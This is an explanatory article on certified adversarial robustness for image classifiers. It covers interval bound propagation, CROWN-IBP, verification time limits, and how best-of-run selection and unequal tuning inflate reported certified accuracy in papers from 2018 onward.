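# Reporting Practices and Selective Tuning in Certified Adversarial Robustness

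## What a certified accuracy figure measures and which choices lie behind it

Research on certified adversarial robustness tries to prove that a classifier will keep its answer for a given input when someone alters that input slightly. It addresses adversarial examples, such as an image that a neural network labels correctly until someone changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Many early defences withstood the attacks known at the time but failed against stronger ones. A certified defence trains or wraps a classifier so that its robustness can be proved instead of inferred from failed attacks.

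Researchers compare these defences mainly by one number, certified accuracy, which they report in a table beside the results of earlier methods. The number relies on mathematical proofs, but it also depends on which network they trained, how and for how long they trained it, and which of several trained networks they reported.

### Clean, certified and attack accuracy

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ that an attacker adds to an input x to alter the predicted class. A robustness proof covers only perturbations up to a radius ε, because no network can be proved robust to changes of unlimited size. Most work on certified training measures size in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. When pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value in the image by up to 8 steps on the usual 0–255 scale. A network is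 robust at x if it predicts the true label for every x + δ with δ within the radius.

Clean accuracy, also called natural or standard accuracy, is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which a program called a verifier has proved that no perturbation within the radius changes the classification. Older papers tend to report verified error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy. Attack accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly after an attack program has searched for a perturbation that causes an error. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point inside the allowed region and repeatedly steps to increase the network's loss, returning to the region whenever a step leaves it.

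True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and attack accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound because a sound verifier certifies only inputs that are robust, but may fail to certify some of them. Attack accuracy is an upper bound because every successful attack produces an actual misclassified image, but an attack can fail even when such an image exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of such a failure. Running 200 steps of PGD from 10 random starts did not change the network's classification of a handwritten eight. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same radius that made the network classify it as a two.

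The gap between the bounds depends on the network. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) is a benchmark that retrains the main certified training methods in one codebase. One of its networks for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) has 64.41% certified accuracy and 67.69% attack accuracy at radius 2/255, which leaves 328 of the 10,000 test images with neither a proof nor a counterexample. Mao et al. also trained a network only on PGD-perturbed images, without trying to make it easier to verify. Its attack accuracy was higher, at 72.41%, but they put its certified accuracy at about zero because the verifier could not settle any of the first ten images in 1000 seconds each. That network may still be the more robust of the two, since a low certified accuracy can mean that a network is fragile or only that it is hard to analyse.

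### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest way to get a proof is interval bound propagation (IBP), which pushes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron through the network, layer by layer. Mao and colleagues illustrate it with a toy network, y = 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2), where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and both inputs lie somewhere in [−1, 1]. The calculation takes three steps:

1. The sum x1 + x2 lies in [−1, 1] + [−1, 1] = [−2, 2].
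2. ReLU cuts off the negative part, which leaves [0, 2].
3. Subtracting from 2 gives 2 − [0, 2] = [0, 2].

This shows that y ≥ 0 for all of the infinitely many allowed inputs without testing any of them. In general, a layer with weight matrix W and bias b turns intervals with centre μ and half-width r into intervals with centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| is the matrix of absolute values. The whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice. For a classifier, the result is an interval for each class's score, and the input counts as certified if the lower bound for the true class exceeds the upper bounds of all the others.

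The interval is exact in the toy network, but often it is not, because IBP treats neurons as if they varied independently. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons that both compute ReLU(x1 + x2), and its output is the difference between them. The output is always 0, but IBP assigns [0, 2] to each neuron and so computes [−2, 2] for the output. That interval is too loose to prove that the output is never negative.

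### Incomplete and complete verification

IBP is an example of incomplete verification, a fast check whose proofs are valid but which may fail to prove a true claim. Complete verification would settle every case given enough time. Many complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases until the fast bounds are enough to settle each one. In the example just given, one can split on the sign of x1 + x2. If the sum is negative, both neurons output 0, and if it is positive, both output the sum, so their difference, the network's output, is 0 either way. Two cases are enough here, but each additional neuron whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, and in a network with thousands of such neurons the search may not finish in a reasonable time.

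Researchers set a time limit per input and count any input still undecided as not certified. Gowal and colleagues allowed an exact solver ten minutes per image, then tried a less computationally demanding relaxation, and treated the image as attackable if both failed. Mao and colleagues allowed 1000 seconds. A longer limit can only add certificates, so the same network can score higher with a longer limit or a faster machine. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, also used 1000 seconds on CIFAR-10, but their graphics processor was much faster than Mao and colleagues', so the same limit allowed more search. When they cut the limit to 100 seconds, the total verification time for one method's networks fell from 1311 hours to 208. Certified accuracies were somewhat lower, but mostly the same configurations remained the best. A short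 limit may therefore be good enough for choosing between networks, but the resulting figures should not be compared with those from a long limit.

The choice between a fast, incomplete verifier and a complete one affects certified accuracy far more than the choice between two good complete verifiers. The CIFAR-10 network with 64.41% certified accuracy under a complete verifier was trained with MTL-IBP, which mixes a loss on attacked images with a loss on IBP bounds. Mao and colleagues could certify only 0.62% of the test images for this network with IBP alone, and 23.31% with CROWN-IBP, which adds tighter linear bounds in a backward pass. For a network they trained with IBP alone, the three figures were much closer, at 54.22% with IBP, 54.57% with CROWN-IBP and 55.99% with a complete verifier. A method that usually gives tighter bounds can also give looser ones on a particular network. *Towards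 Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports results for a small network trained with IBP on handwritten digits at radius 0.3. Its certified accuracy was 89.32% with IBP, 34.74% with CROWN, which is usually much tighter, and 2.23% with a third technique based on linear relaxation. Training had shaped the network to suit IBP, the verifier used in training. When Mao and colleagues ran two good complete verifiers on one CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the results differed on only 15 of 10,000 images.

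### The training loss and its schedule

Certified training optimises a network so that such proofs succeed. Gowal and colleagues minimise a weighted sum:

κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · (verified loss)

The clean loss is the ordinary classification loss on the unperturbed image. To compute the verified loss, the training program replaces the network's scores with the most pessimistic ones the bounds allow, which are the lower bound for the true class and the upper bound for every other class, and applies the same loss function. The verified loss is at least as large as the loss under the worst real perturbation, so reducing it lowers the limit on that loss. At radius zero, the clean and verified losses are equal.

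The weight κ sets the balance between clean and certified accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained the same large network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with CROWN-IBP bounds under several settings of κ. When κ fell from 1 to 0.5 during training, the network reached 54.53% clean and 30.45% certified accuracy. With κ at zero throughout, it reached 45.98% clean and 33.06% certified accuracy. Neither network is better on both measures, and an author who wants to report a high certified accuracy will choose the one with lower clean accuracy.

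IBP bounds are so loose on an untrained network that training directly at the full radius often diverges, so researchers train in stages. Warm-up lasts a few epochs at most (an epoch is one pass over the training data) and minimises only the clean loss. Ramp-up raises the radius from zero to its target, and usually lowers κ at the same time. The rest of training runs at the full radius. Terms differ between papers. Mao and colleagues call the ramp-up the warmup phase, and theirs takes 20 of 70 epochs on handwritten digits.

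Networks can be trained at a larger radius than the one in the results table, which can make them generalise better at the smaller radius. Zhang and colleagues trained at 0.4 for tests at 0.3, and on CIFAR-10 at 8.8/255 for tests at 8/255. They took the CIFAR-10 factor of 1.1 from the networks of Gowal and colleagues, and note in a footnote that the earlier paper does not mention it explicitly.

### The usual benchmarks

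Since 2021, most papers on certified training have reported results for one seven-layer convolutional network, CNN7, on five combinations of dataset and radius. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Tiny ImageNet contains somewhat larger colour photographs in 200 classes. The table gives the accuracies that Mao and colleagues measured for CNN7 after MTL-IBP training, alongside the clean accuracy of the same architecture after ordinary training.

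| Dataset | Radius | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, MTL-IBP | Certified, MTL-IBP | Attack, MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.18% | 98.37% | 98.44% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.50% | 98.74% | 93.90% | 94.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.27% | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.27% | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 47.96% | 35.97% | 27.73% | 28.49% |

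On MNIST at 0.1, there is so little room for improvement that a new method can gain tenths of a point at most. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certification greatly reduces accuracy, and the network mislabels almost half of the images even without an attack.

### What an author decides before the number appears

Some of the decisions concern the network and its training. A larger architecture may certify more inputs. On MNIST at radius 0.3, Mao and colleagues counted 771 uncertified digits for a five-layer network trained with IBP and 620 for CNN7. The training schedule includes the lengths of warm-up and ramp-up, the training radius, the learning rate and the epochs at which it drops. The loss weights include κ, or its equivalent in newer methods, and the weights of any regularisation terms. Kaulen and colleagues list ten adjustable settings shared by all the methods they compare, plus two more for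 IBP and four more for MTL-IBP. The seed, which fixes the random choices of a training run, can also affect the result. In the experiments of Mao and colleagues, the certified accuracy of IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 had a standard deviation of 0.68 percentage points over three seeds with nothing else changed.

Authors also choose the verifier, the time limit and the test images. Gowal and colleagues always use the complete test set. An author short of computing time may verify a subset instead, which increases the sampling error. At a certified accuracy of 64%, the standard error is about half a percentage point with 10,000 randomly drawn images and about one and a half points with 1,000.

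Finally, researchers have to decide what counts as a good result, since clean and certified accuracy trade off against each other. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy and regarded any gain in clean accuracy as a bonus. Others have maximised the sum of the two. According to Kaulen and colleagues, most papers do not report the tuning objective or method.

### A claim about a network and a claim about a method

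A row in such a table can support two different claims. The 64.41% for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 means that a verifier has proved one particular network robust on 6,441 of the 10,000 test images. Each certificate is a theorem about a fixed function, so although a bug in the verifier could make it false, it doesn't matter whether the author trained one network or kept the best of five hundred. The percentage can also be used to estimate how the network would do on new images, and then it does matter whether the author picked the network for its test score.

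The same row can also be read as a claim about the method, that training with MTL-IBP tends to produce better networks than training with competing methods. That claim extends to networks nobody has trained yet, with other seeds and perhaps on other data, and no certificate covers those. To support it, an author would have to give the competing methods the same architecture, verifier and time limit and a comparable amount of tuning, and repeat the runs enough times to distinguish a real difference from chance. Mao and colleagues observe that, because of the resources new runs would require, authors have commonly copied the competing methods' figures from earlier papers, although the verifier and its time limit differed.

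A network's certified accuracy can be correct even if its training recipe's advantage over other recipes disappears on retraining. Kaulen and colleagues held the architecture fixed and used a program to search for good training settings. They trained each candidate configuration (a full choice of architecture, schedule and other settings) once, and kept those that no other candidate beat on both clean and certified accuracy. They then trained the chosen configurations again with three seeds each. On average, some of them now did worse than others on both measures, because they had been "lucky" the first time. The certificates for the networks from the original search were still valid.

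## How picking the best run raises a reported figure

Those configurations scored lower when retrained because a high score usually reflects luck as well as quality, and only the quality carries over to the next run. Reporting the best of several runs therefore gives a higher figure than a new run will reach on average. This selection effect arises in certified training in three ways, which distort different claims.

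### Seeds, test images and unequal effort

A researcher can train one configuration with several seeds and report only the best network. Mao and colleagues note that the figures they quote from earlier papers are each the best of three seeds. Such a figure overstates how well the training method usually performs. The chosen network may still be better than the others, since some seeds do lead to better networks.

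A researcher can also train many configurations and keep the one that certifies the most test images. Part of that network's lead then comes from a chance match with those images, so its score overstates the share of new images that the verifier would certify for it.

The third effect comes from unequal tuning. Someone who tries fifty configurations of a new method and two of an older one will probably find a better network with the new method, even if the methods are equally good. This can happen even when the researcher does all the tuning on separate data and averages over many seeds. The comparison can then mislead even if every reported figure is accurate. More tuning can improve older methods. For example, Mao and colleagues retuned IBP in their own code and raised its certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.3 from the published 93.10% to 93.80%.

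Picking the best run does not make a certificate false, because a proof about one network does not depend on how many others the author discarded. Significance tests are different because they rest on how often chance alone would produce the observed result, and chance is more likely to produce such a result when someone runs twenty tests and reports one.

### How far the best run exceeds the average

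Suppose the scores of k runs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best score is below x only if all k scores are, which has probability Φ((x − μ)/σ)^k, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The expected best score is then μ + cσ, where c depends only on k. The table gives c for three values of k, and the resulting gain for a method whose certified accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across seeds.

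| Number of runs | Expected lead of the best run over the mean | Lead when σ is 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ | 0.25 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.46 points |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 0.75 points |

If an author compares the best of ten runs with a single run of an equally good method, the expected gap is 0.46 points. Each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the best, so the author will seem to have made progress in ten cases out of eleven.

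Reporting the best of three runs for two methods raises both figures, but it raises them equally only if the methods vary equally from seed to seed, so giving each method the same number of tries does not guarantee a fair comparison. Mao and colleagues measured certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 over three seeds. MTL-IBP averaged 35.23% with a standard deviation of 0.18 points. SABR, which computes interval bounds only for a small box around an attacked image, averaged 34.97% with a standard deviation of 0.62 points. If these were the true means and standard deviations, the expected best of three would be 35.38% for MTL-IBP and 35.49% for SABR, so SABR would have the higher reported figure despite its lower average. A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very rough, so this example is only weak evidence about the two methods.

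Using one fixed seed for every run, as Mao and colleagues did in their main experiments, stops an author from picking the best seed. But tuning with that seed can still raise the reported figure, because the search favours configurations that happen to do well with it. Their main figure is higher than their three-seed average in 23 of the 30 combinations of method and benchmark. The mean difference over all 30 is only 0.13 points, but for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it is 0.67 points (55.99% against an average of 55.32%).

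### Sampling error and shared luck

Even a network that nobody selected has an uncertain score, because the test images are a sample. If the verifier would certify a share p of all images of that kind, the certified accuracy on n independently drawn images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 10,000 images, this is about 0.48 percentage points at 63%, a typical level for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 0.24 points at 93.6%, a typical level for MNIST at 0.3. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) repeatedly redrew the data for three classification tasks and found that the formula closely matched the variation they saw.

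Putting this sampling error into the formula for the expected maximum gives too high an estimate of the overstatement. For a researcher who picked the best of 100 equally good CIFAR-10 networks on the test set, it gives 2.51 × 0.48, or about 1.2 points, because it treats each network's luck as separate. If the test set happens to contain many easy images, the scores of all the networks rise together, but this doesn't affect which one is picked. Only the luck that the networks do not share can influence the choice. If the errors of any two scores have correlation ρ, the expected overstatement shrinks from cσ to cσ√(1 − ρ), where σ is the sampling error. It shrinks further if some of the networks are better than others, because luck then has less influence on the choice.

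In practice, classifiers' errors are highly correlated. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, whereas independent errors would have given 62%. For classifiers of equal accuracy, this similarity reduces the overstatement from picking the best one by a little over a third. Networks from a large random search over training settings on CIFAR-10 were also highly similar. Mania and colleagues offer this similarity as one explanation for why new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet revealed little overfitting to the old ones. Their evidence concerns clean accuracy, but in at least one case certified networks overlap even more.

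### The 368 images that separate six methods

Mao and colleagues took six networks for MNIST at radius 0.3, each trained with a different method, and counted how many of the six had a certificate for each test image. All six had one for 9,180 images, and none had one for 452. The methods differed only on the other 368 images. If the networks had failed independently, all six would have had certificates for about 6,816 images, and practically every image would have had at least one.

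The detailed counts imply that an average pair of these networks disagrees on about 163 of the 10,000 images, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.86. The sampling error that the networks do not share is therefore about 0.09 points instead of 0.24, so picking the best of 100 equally good networks this similar would overstate the chosen network's accuracy by about 0.23 points instead of 0.60.

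The overlap also makes comparisons more precise, because an image that both networks certify, or that neither does, contributes nothing to the difference between their scores. When the gap is small, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the number of images that only one network certifies, divided by n. For 163 such images this is 0.13 points, so a gap of 0.25 points is significant at the usual 5% level. If the networks had independent sampling errors of 0.24 points each, the standard error would be 0.34 points, and the gap would have to reach about 0.67 points.

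McNemar's test compares two networks using the images that only one of them certifies. Let b be the number that only the first network certifies and c the number that only the second certifies. If the networks are equally good, each of these images is equally likely to count toward b or c. The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Mao and colleagues provide the numbers for one such comparison, between two networks they trained with IBP on MNIST at radius 0.3. The verifier certified 245 images only for the seven-layer CNN7 and 94 only for a five-layer network. The statistic is 151²/339, or about 67, so this CNN7 is clearly the better network. The differences between training methods are much smaller. TAPS, which uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, has the highest of the six CNN7 scores, 93.95%.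 Its network has 15 more certified images than plain IBP's. If the two networks' results differ on as many images as the average pair's do, the statistic is only about 1.4, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

McNemar's test needs the result for each image, so a reader cannot apply it to a table of percentages. It also assumes that nobody used the same images to choose the networks. Even when both conditions are met, its conclusion covers only the two networks compared. Training a CNN7 with another seed could change which images are certified, and the test does not account for that variation.

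### Reporting the score for each tuning budget

To support a claim about methods, researchers also have to account for tuning and retraining. The general remedies come from other areas of machine learning. In certified training, Mao et al. (2025) and Kaulen et al. (2026) repeated runs with three seeds, which captures some of the variation but not the effect of luck in the search for settings.

In *Show Your Work*, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) propose replacing the single best score with a curve. For each number of trials n, the curve shows the expected best score among n randomly chosen configurations, measured on validation data (data set aside for tuning). Drawing it requires no new runs, because it can be estimated from the scores already collected in the search. With B scores sorted from lowest to highest, the estimated probability that the best of n draws is the j-th score is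 (j/B)^n − ((j − 1)/B)^n. The expected best score is the average of the scores weighted by these probabilities.

Mao and colleagues trained networks with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, using four strengths of a penalty that pushes the weights towards zero, and obtained certified accuracies of 54.11%, 55.01%, 55.45% and 55.99%. If the four strengths are treated as random draws, the expected best score is 55.14% for one trial, 55.52% for two and 55.79% for four. Reporting these expected scores, rather than only the highest score of 55.99%, shows readers roughly what they would get with fewer trials.

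The estimate for two trials is a little too low, because the formula lets the same run count as both draws. Averaging the better score over all pairs of different runs gives 55.65%. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that the original estimator is biased and tends to err downwards, and derived an unbiased replacement. They also found that the confidence intervals usually computed for the curve are poor. The correction matters most when n is close to the number of runs available.

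Curves for two methods can cross. Card and colleagues tried 50 random configurations each of a simple logistic regression and a convolutional network on classifying sentences by sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets below ten trials, and the convolutional network did better with larger ones. The better method therefore depended on how much tuning the user could do, which a comparison of the two best scores would not have shown.

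The calculation assumes that the configurations are independent random draws from a stated range. It does not cover tuning by hand, where each trial depends on the last, or automated searches that learn from earlier trials. Giving each method the same number of trials may also be unfair, as Card and colleagues acknowledge. One method may have more settings to search, and years of experience may have already narrowed the sensible range for an older method. They point out that if a method with a small tuning budget beats one with a large budget, more tuning of the winner cannot reverse the result. If the method with the large budget wins, either the method or the budget may be responsible.

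Readers can apply this reasoning only if papers report their tuning budgets. Card and colleagues checked 50 papers with experiments from a 2018 language-processing conference. Five reported the number of tuning trials, and four reported the ranges searched.

### Repeating the whole procedure

Retraining with new seeds leaves out much of the variation in results. Bouthillier and colleagues measured the sources of variation separately on five tasks, including image classification on CIFAR-10. They varied the starting weights, the order of the training data and several other random choices 200 times each, holding everything else fixed. Redrawing the training and test data caused the most variation. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, and independent searches for the best settings caused about as much as changing the starting weights.

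Their ideal procedure repeats everything for each measurement, including the search for settings. If a search takes T training runs, k measurements take about k × T runs. The common shortcut is to search once and then retrain the winning configuration k times, which takes only k + T runs. But all k measurements then depend on the luck of that one search. If V is the variance of a single measurement and ρ the correlation between measurements, their average has variance

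V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρV

and the second term does not vanish however large k becomes. With a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of retrainings is worth only two independent repeats of the full procedure. This was also the best that Bouthillier and colleagues achieved on any task by varying only the starting weights. When they varied everything except the search, the limit rose to the equivalent of between 2 and 100 full repeats, depending on the task, at about one fifty-first of the cost of the ideal procedure.

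"Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks" recommends comparing two methods by estimating how often one beats the other when both are rerun. A method is accepted as better if its share of wins is reliably above 50% and may plausibly exceed 75%. In simulations with 50 runs per method, this rule missed about 30% of real improvements and had a false alarm rate of about 5%. Comparing single runs missed about 75% of real improvements and had a false alarm rate of about 10%. Three seeds are too few for this rule, because one of two equally good methods will win all three comparisons a quarter of the time.

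All this assumes that the researcher can retrain both methods. Bouthillier and colleagues state that their analysis does not apply to finished models supplied by others, where the test data are the only remaining source of variation. McNemar's test is useful in that situation.

Tuning can also distort a ranking when every method goes through the same procedure. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed this with three older types of classifier on thirteen small data sets, most of which came with 100 different splits into training and test data. When they retuned every classifier for every split, the average ranks were 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08, practically a tie. Many researchers had instead tuned on the first five splits and used the median settings for the rest. When Cawley and Talbot applied this shortcut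 to only one of the classifiers, kernel ridge regression, its average rank improved to 1.23 and its lead became statistically significant, although the learning algorithm had not changed.

Applying the shortcut to all the classifiers did not cancel the bias. On five of the thirteen data sets, it inflated the measured performance of kernel ridge regression significantly more than that of a classifier based on Gaussian processes. In further experiments, the shortcut inflated scores most for tuning procedures whose results varied most from sample to sample. Taking the best of three seeds similarly favors the training method whose results vary more from seed to seed.

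Cawley and Talbot conclude that tuning is part of training, and that a researcher should redo it from scratch for every new sample of data. This requires data that can be split repeatedly and enough computing time for the extra runs. Their training sets had between 140 and 1,300 examples, and the biases they found reached one percentage point on one data set. Because the training sets were so small, readers should not expect biases of the same size on CIFAR-10 or MNIST.

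Computing time is a serious obstacle to repeating the search in certified training. Mao and colleagues needed about 10 hours to train one MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 75 hours to verify it. Ten repeats of a search over twenty configurations would take about 17,000 hours on the same graphics processor, or nearly two years, for one method on one benchmark. Verification accounts for almost nine tenths of that time, so a shorter verification time limit during the search would save most of it.

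## 2018 to 2020: hand-tuned results and the first report over many networks

Computing time also affected the first comparisons between certified training methods. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained networks on a linear relaxation, a bound that encloses each ReLU between straight lines. Such bounds are usually much tighter than interval bounds but take longer to compute. With a faster version of the method, Gowal and colleagues needed two minutes per epoch to train a small network on MNIST, compared with 3.5 seconds with IBP. They could not train their largest network with this faster version.

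Mirman, Gehr and Vechev had already trained networks with interval bounds in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (2018). Gowal and colleagues used the same bounds with a different loss function. They also merged the last layer with the comparison between classes, which gives a tighter result than bounding each class score separately. In their abstract, they credit the method's success to the loss and to "careful tuning of hyper-parameters".

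### Rerun and quoted figures

The main results table in Gowal and colleagues' paper combines results from networks they trained with results quoted from earlier papers. It includes both kinds for the faster version of Wong and Kolter's method. The figures below are verified errors, so lower is better.

| Benchmark | Wong and colleagues, quoted | Wong and colleagues, rerun | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
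| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.67% | 3.01% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 43.10% | 26.92% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.11% | 49.96% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% | 79.21% | 67.96% |

On MNIST at 0.3, the two figures for the same method differ by 16 points. The clean errors are close (14.87% quoted, 13.52% rerun), so most of the gap probably comes from the verifier. Gowal and colleagues used an exact solver, while the quoted figure comes from a looser bound. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the rerun was almost four points worse than the quoted figure despite the stronger verifier. Its clean error was also about four points worse, so the quoted result probably came from better training settings. IBP ties with the rerun there but is clearly worse than the quoted result, as Gowal and colleagues acknowledge.

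The choice of baseline also affects the claimed improvement. The IBP paper's abstract reports that IBP reduced verified error on MNIST at perturbation radius 0.1 from 3.67% to 2.23%, or by 1.44 points. Against the paper's own rerun of the baseline with the same solver, the reduction is 0.78 points.

Gowal and colleagues listed several reasons for caution about the quoted figures. One of the MNIST results came from 1,000 test images, so its 4.4% error has a standard error of about 0.65 percentage points. A CIFAR-10 result of 73.33% was for a radius of 7.65/255, slightly smaller than 8/255. They moved the figures from Mirman and colleagues to an appendix because different image normalisation had led to different radii. A year later, Zhang and colleagues included all these figures in their main table without the warnings.

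The IBP figures also came from the best of several networks. For MNIST, Gowal and colleagues trained three network sizes at four radii each, and for each test radius they reported the network with the lowest verified error. They had trained on both the training and validation images, so they could only use the test images to choose. With only twelve candidates, this selection is very unlikely to have changed the ranking where the gaps were as large as those at radius 0.3.

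### The verified error of 68.44%

In October 2018, Gowal and colleagues reported a verified error of 72.91% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the first version of their paper. In a later version, they reported 67.96% with the exact solver and 68.44% with IBP as the verifier. The paper also appeared at a computer vision conference under a new title, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019).

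Between the two versions, the network's last hidden layer grew from 200 to 512 neurons, which increased its size on CIFAR-10 from about 7 million weights to 17 million. Training probably became much longer as well. The first version describes 350 epochs, while Zhang and colleagues, who say they followed the IBP paper's settings, trained for 3,200.

The new network was easier to verify but no harder to attack. Its clean error was higher (50.51% against 47.91%), and so was its error under PGD attack (65.23% against 64.53%). The improvement came from a drop in the share of images with neither a proof nor a successful attack, from 8.38% to 2.73%.

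Zhang and colleagues also note in a footnote that Gowal and colleagues reached 68.44% verified error by adding a loss on PGD-attacked images to the training objective. Without that loss, the verified error was 73.52% with IBP as the verifier, or 72.91% with an exact solver, the same figure as in the first version. IBP's defining objective is a weighted sum of clean and verified loss and has no such term, so the best published result for "IBP" came from IBP combined with adversarial training.

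Zhang and colleagues learned this directly from the IBP authors, two of whom, Gowal and Stanforth, also co-wrote the newer paper. An outside group trying to reproduce 68.44% from the published loss would have fallen about five points short without knowing why. The training radius posed a similar problem. It was 1.1 times the test radius, but Gowal and colleagues described the two as equal on CIFAR-10.

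### How CROWN-IBP works

Zhang and colleagues introduced CROWN-IBP to help at the start of training, when IBP bounds are loosest. It first runs ordinary IBP, which computes an interval [l, u] for each neuron's value z before the ReLU. If the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the ReLU needs no approximation, because it either always outputs z or always outputs zero.

If the interval contains zero, the program encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line is z itself if u is larger than |l|, and zero otherwise. For the interval [−1, 3], this gives

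z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ ¾z + ¾

A second pass works backwards from the output. It starts with the difference between the score of the true class and that of another class, and replaces each ReLU by its lower line where its weight is positive and by its upper line where its weight is negative. When the pass reaches the input, the result is a lower bound on the difference that is linear in the pixel values. Its minimum over all allowed perturbations is easy to find, because each pixel can be set to whichever end of its range makes the bound smaller.

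The backward pass tracks dependencies that IBP ignores. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and a network computes ReLU(x + 3) − ReLU(x + 2), which always equals 1. IBP assigns [2, 4] to the first neuron and [1, 3] to the second, so its interval for the output is [−1, 3], and it cannot prove that the output is positive. Both neurons are linear on this range, so x cancels in the backward pass and the bound is exactly 1.

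The original CROWN method repeats the backward pass for every neuron in every layer. CROWN-IBP runs it only for the output, so it needs far less computation than CROWN, but still more than IBP. Training the large CIFAR-10 network on four graphics processors took Zhang and colleagues about 25 hours with CROWN-IBP and 11 hours with IBP. If both methods get the same number of trials, CROWN-IBP therefore gets more than twice the computing time.

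The training loss uses a weighted average of the two bounds, with weight β on the backward bound and 1 − β on the IBP bound. During ramp-up β falls from 1 to 0, so the final phase is plain IBP training. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 because linear relaxations were known to do better than IBP there. They did not search over β.

### How much CROWN-IBP gained over IBP

Zhang and colleagues' lowest verified error with CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 66.94%. This is 1.50 points below the published 68.44%, 6.58 points below the 73.52% without the extra loss, and 3.87 points below the 70.81% from the best of their own IBP reruns.

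They recommend the comparison with 73.52%. Leaving out the network with the extra loss makes sense for measuring what the tighter bounds contribute, since CROWN-IBP did not use that loss either. But the 73.52% network also differs from theirs in its schedule and in κ, the weight on the clean loss. Their other results allow comparisons that change one thing at a time.

| Network | Verified error | Improvement on the row above |
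|---|---|---|
| IBP as first trained, κ falling to 0.5 | 73.52% | |
| IBP with the newer schedule, κ falling to 0.5 | 72.68% | 0.84 points |
| IBP with the newer schedule, κ at zero | 71.22% | 1.46 points |
| CROWN-IBP with the newer schedule, κ at zero | 66.94% | 4.28 points |

So about a third of the 6.58 points came from changes that also helped IBP. When both methods used the same schedule and κ, CROWN-IBP led by 4.28 points with κ at 0, 3.13 with κ falling from 1 to 0.5, and 3.05 with κ falling from 1 to 0. Retraining the best CROWN-IBP network once on different hardware changed its verified error by only 0.17 points, so leads of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

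For a reader who wants the best available network by any method, the relevant comparison is the 68.44% verified error of the published network trained with the added attack loss. Clean error then matters too, and that network's was 50.51%, against 54.02% for the CROWN-IBP network with 66.94% verified error. None of the three CROWN-IBP networks in the main table beats the older one on both measures. Zhang and colleagues did not report CROWN-IBP with the added attack loss, so their results don't show whether the two improvements would have added up.

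At 2/255, the main difficulty in comparing results is that they come from different verifiers. Zhang and colleagues state that CROWN-IBP reduced the verified error from 55.88% to 46.03%, almost ten points. The higher figure is for a network from Gowal and colleagues, verified with IBP. The lower one comes from the tighter CROWN-IBP bound, which users are told to select for the newer network in the released code's instructions, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms. With an exact solver, the older network had a verified error of 49.98%, which reduces the gap to 3.95 points. An exact solver would probably also have lowered the newer network's figure, so the true gap may be larger, but it can't be calculated from these numbers.

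Zhang and colleagues also describe the 2/255 result as the first time an IBP-based method had outperformed Wong and colleagues. Their verified error was 46.03%, against a quoted 46.11%, a difference of eight test images. When they retrained their network on other hardware, its verified error fell by 0.53 points.

### The study over many architectures

The same paper contains an early attempt to avoid such dependence on single networks. Zhang and colleagues compared IBP and CROWN-IBP on 18 architectures for MNIST and 17 for CIFAR-10 "to discourage hand-tuning on a small set of models". They designed the networks themselves, using two to four convolutional layers with 4 to 128 filters each, followed by one or two fully connected layers. Each network takes at most a few hours to train on one GPU.

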